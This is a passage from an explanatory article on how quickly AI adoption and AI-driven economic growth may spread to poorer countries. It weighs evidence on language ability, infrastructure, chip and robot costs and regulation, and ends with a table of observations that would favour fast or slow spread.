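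Some barriers can also fall quickly. In South Korea, 25.9% of working-age people used AI in early 2025 and 40.6% did a year later. One reason was that models became much better at Korean. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the country's college entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. But South Korea already had good power supplies, fast internet and a skilled workforce, so better language skills may raise AI use less in countries that lack these.

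AI could even supply some of the missing skills. The essay suggests that a Nigerian chemical plant short of engineers might get some of the expertise it lacks from an AI model. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper on sub-Saharan Africa, reports that AI advice to farmers, some of it sent by text message, has already raised yields and incomes by more than 10%. It also notes that the region skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones.

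Very high returns could also shorten the lag. Latham-Proença's historical evidence comes from tractors, telephones and computers, and no country gave up growth of 18% a year by adopting them late. Strong incentives would help most where firms could adopt AI but haven't, and least where firms have no electricity.

### Reasons to expect AI to spread slowly

Running a model on a large scale takes chips and power, even if the model is free. Schindler and colleagues warn that cloud services, data centres and specialised chips may remain expensive and concentrated in a few countries, and that geopolitical divisions affect access to them. Export controls can keep the most advanced chips out of a country. A firm can rent computing power from abroad, but it pays world prices for it, while the wages it saves are local. An AI service that costs $3,000 a year and saves a fifth of a worker's time would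 save $13,000 worth of labour in Seattle but $400 worth in Lilongwe.

For sub-Saharan Africa, Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI would raise productivity by only 0.2% over the next decade under current conditions, partly because electricity is unreliable, internet access is expensive, skills are scarce and a large share of people work in farming. With faster adoption and better infrastructure, the gain could reach 2.1%, and GDP could be about 4% higher. Neither estimate is based on anything like full automation, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the essay's scenario. But the difference between them suggests that local conditions could matter more than access to AI models.

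Regulation could widen or narrow the gap between countries. Poor rules on data and security can discourage firms from using AI, and Fan and Nguyen find that countries' regulatory readiness helps predict how concentrated AI use is. Strict rules in rich countries could narrow the gap by slowing progress at the frontier. According to the essay, this probably would not be enough, because competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules.

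### Which observations would favour fast or slow spread

Latham-Proença's lag formula suggests that AI may spread between countries faster in office work than in physical work. If the cost of AI software halved every year, a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would be about three years behind in automating office work. If the cost of robots halved every three years, it would be ten years behind in automating physical work. Most work in the poorest countries is physical, so a short lag in adopting chatbots is weak evidence that the lag in growth will be short.

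| Observation | Would favour fast spread | Would favour slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of AI's value in developing economies, on Fan and Nguyen's index | Falls from about 1 towards the 0.4–0.5 of rich countries | Stays near 1 while more people use AI |
| Cost of robots and other automated machines | Halves every year or two | Halves every three years or more slowly |
| Interest rates in poorer countries | Stay close to those at the frontier | Rise as investors move money to the frontier |
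| Power and internet connections | Improve before demand for AI takes off | Remain the main limit on firms that want to use AI |
| Growth in poorer countries once the frontier accelerates | Speeds up within about five years | Stays at its old rate for ten years or more |

Growth rates would be the most direct evidence, but they are no use until growth at the frontier accelerates. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, a decade into the takeoff, poorer countries would still be growing by 2.5% a year, and no one could tell from their own statistics whether a boost was about to arrive.
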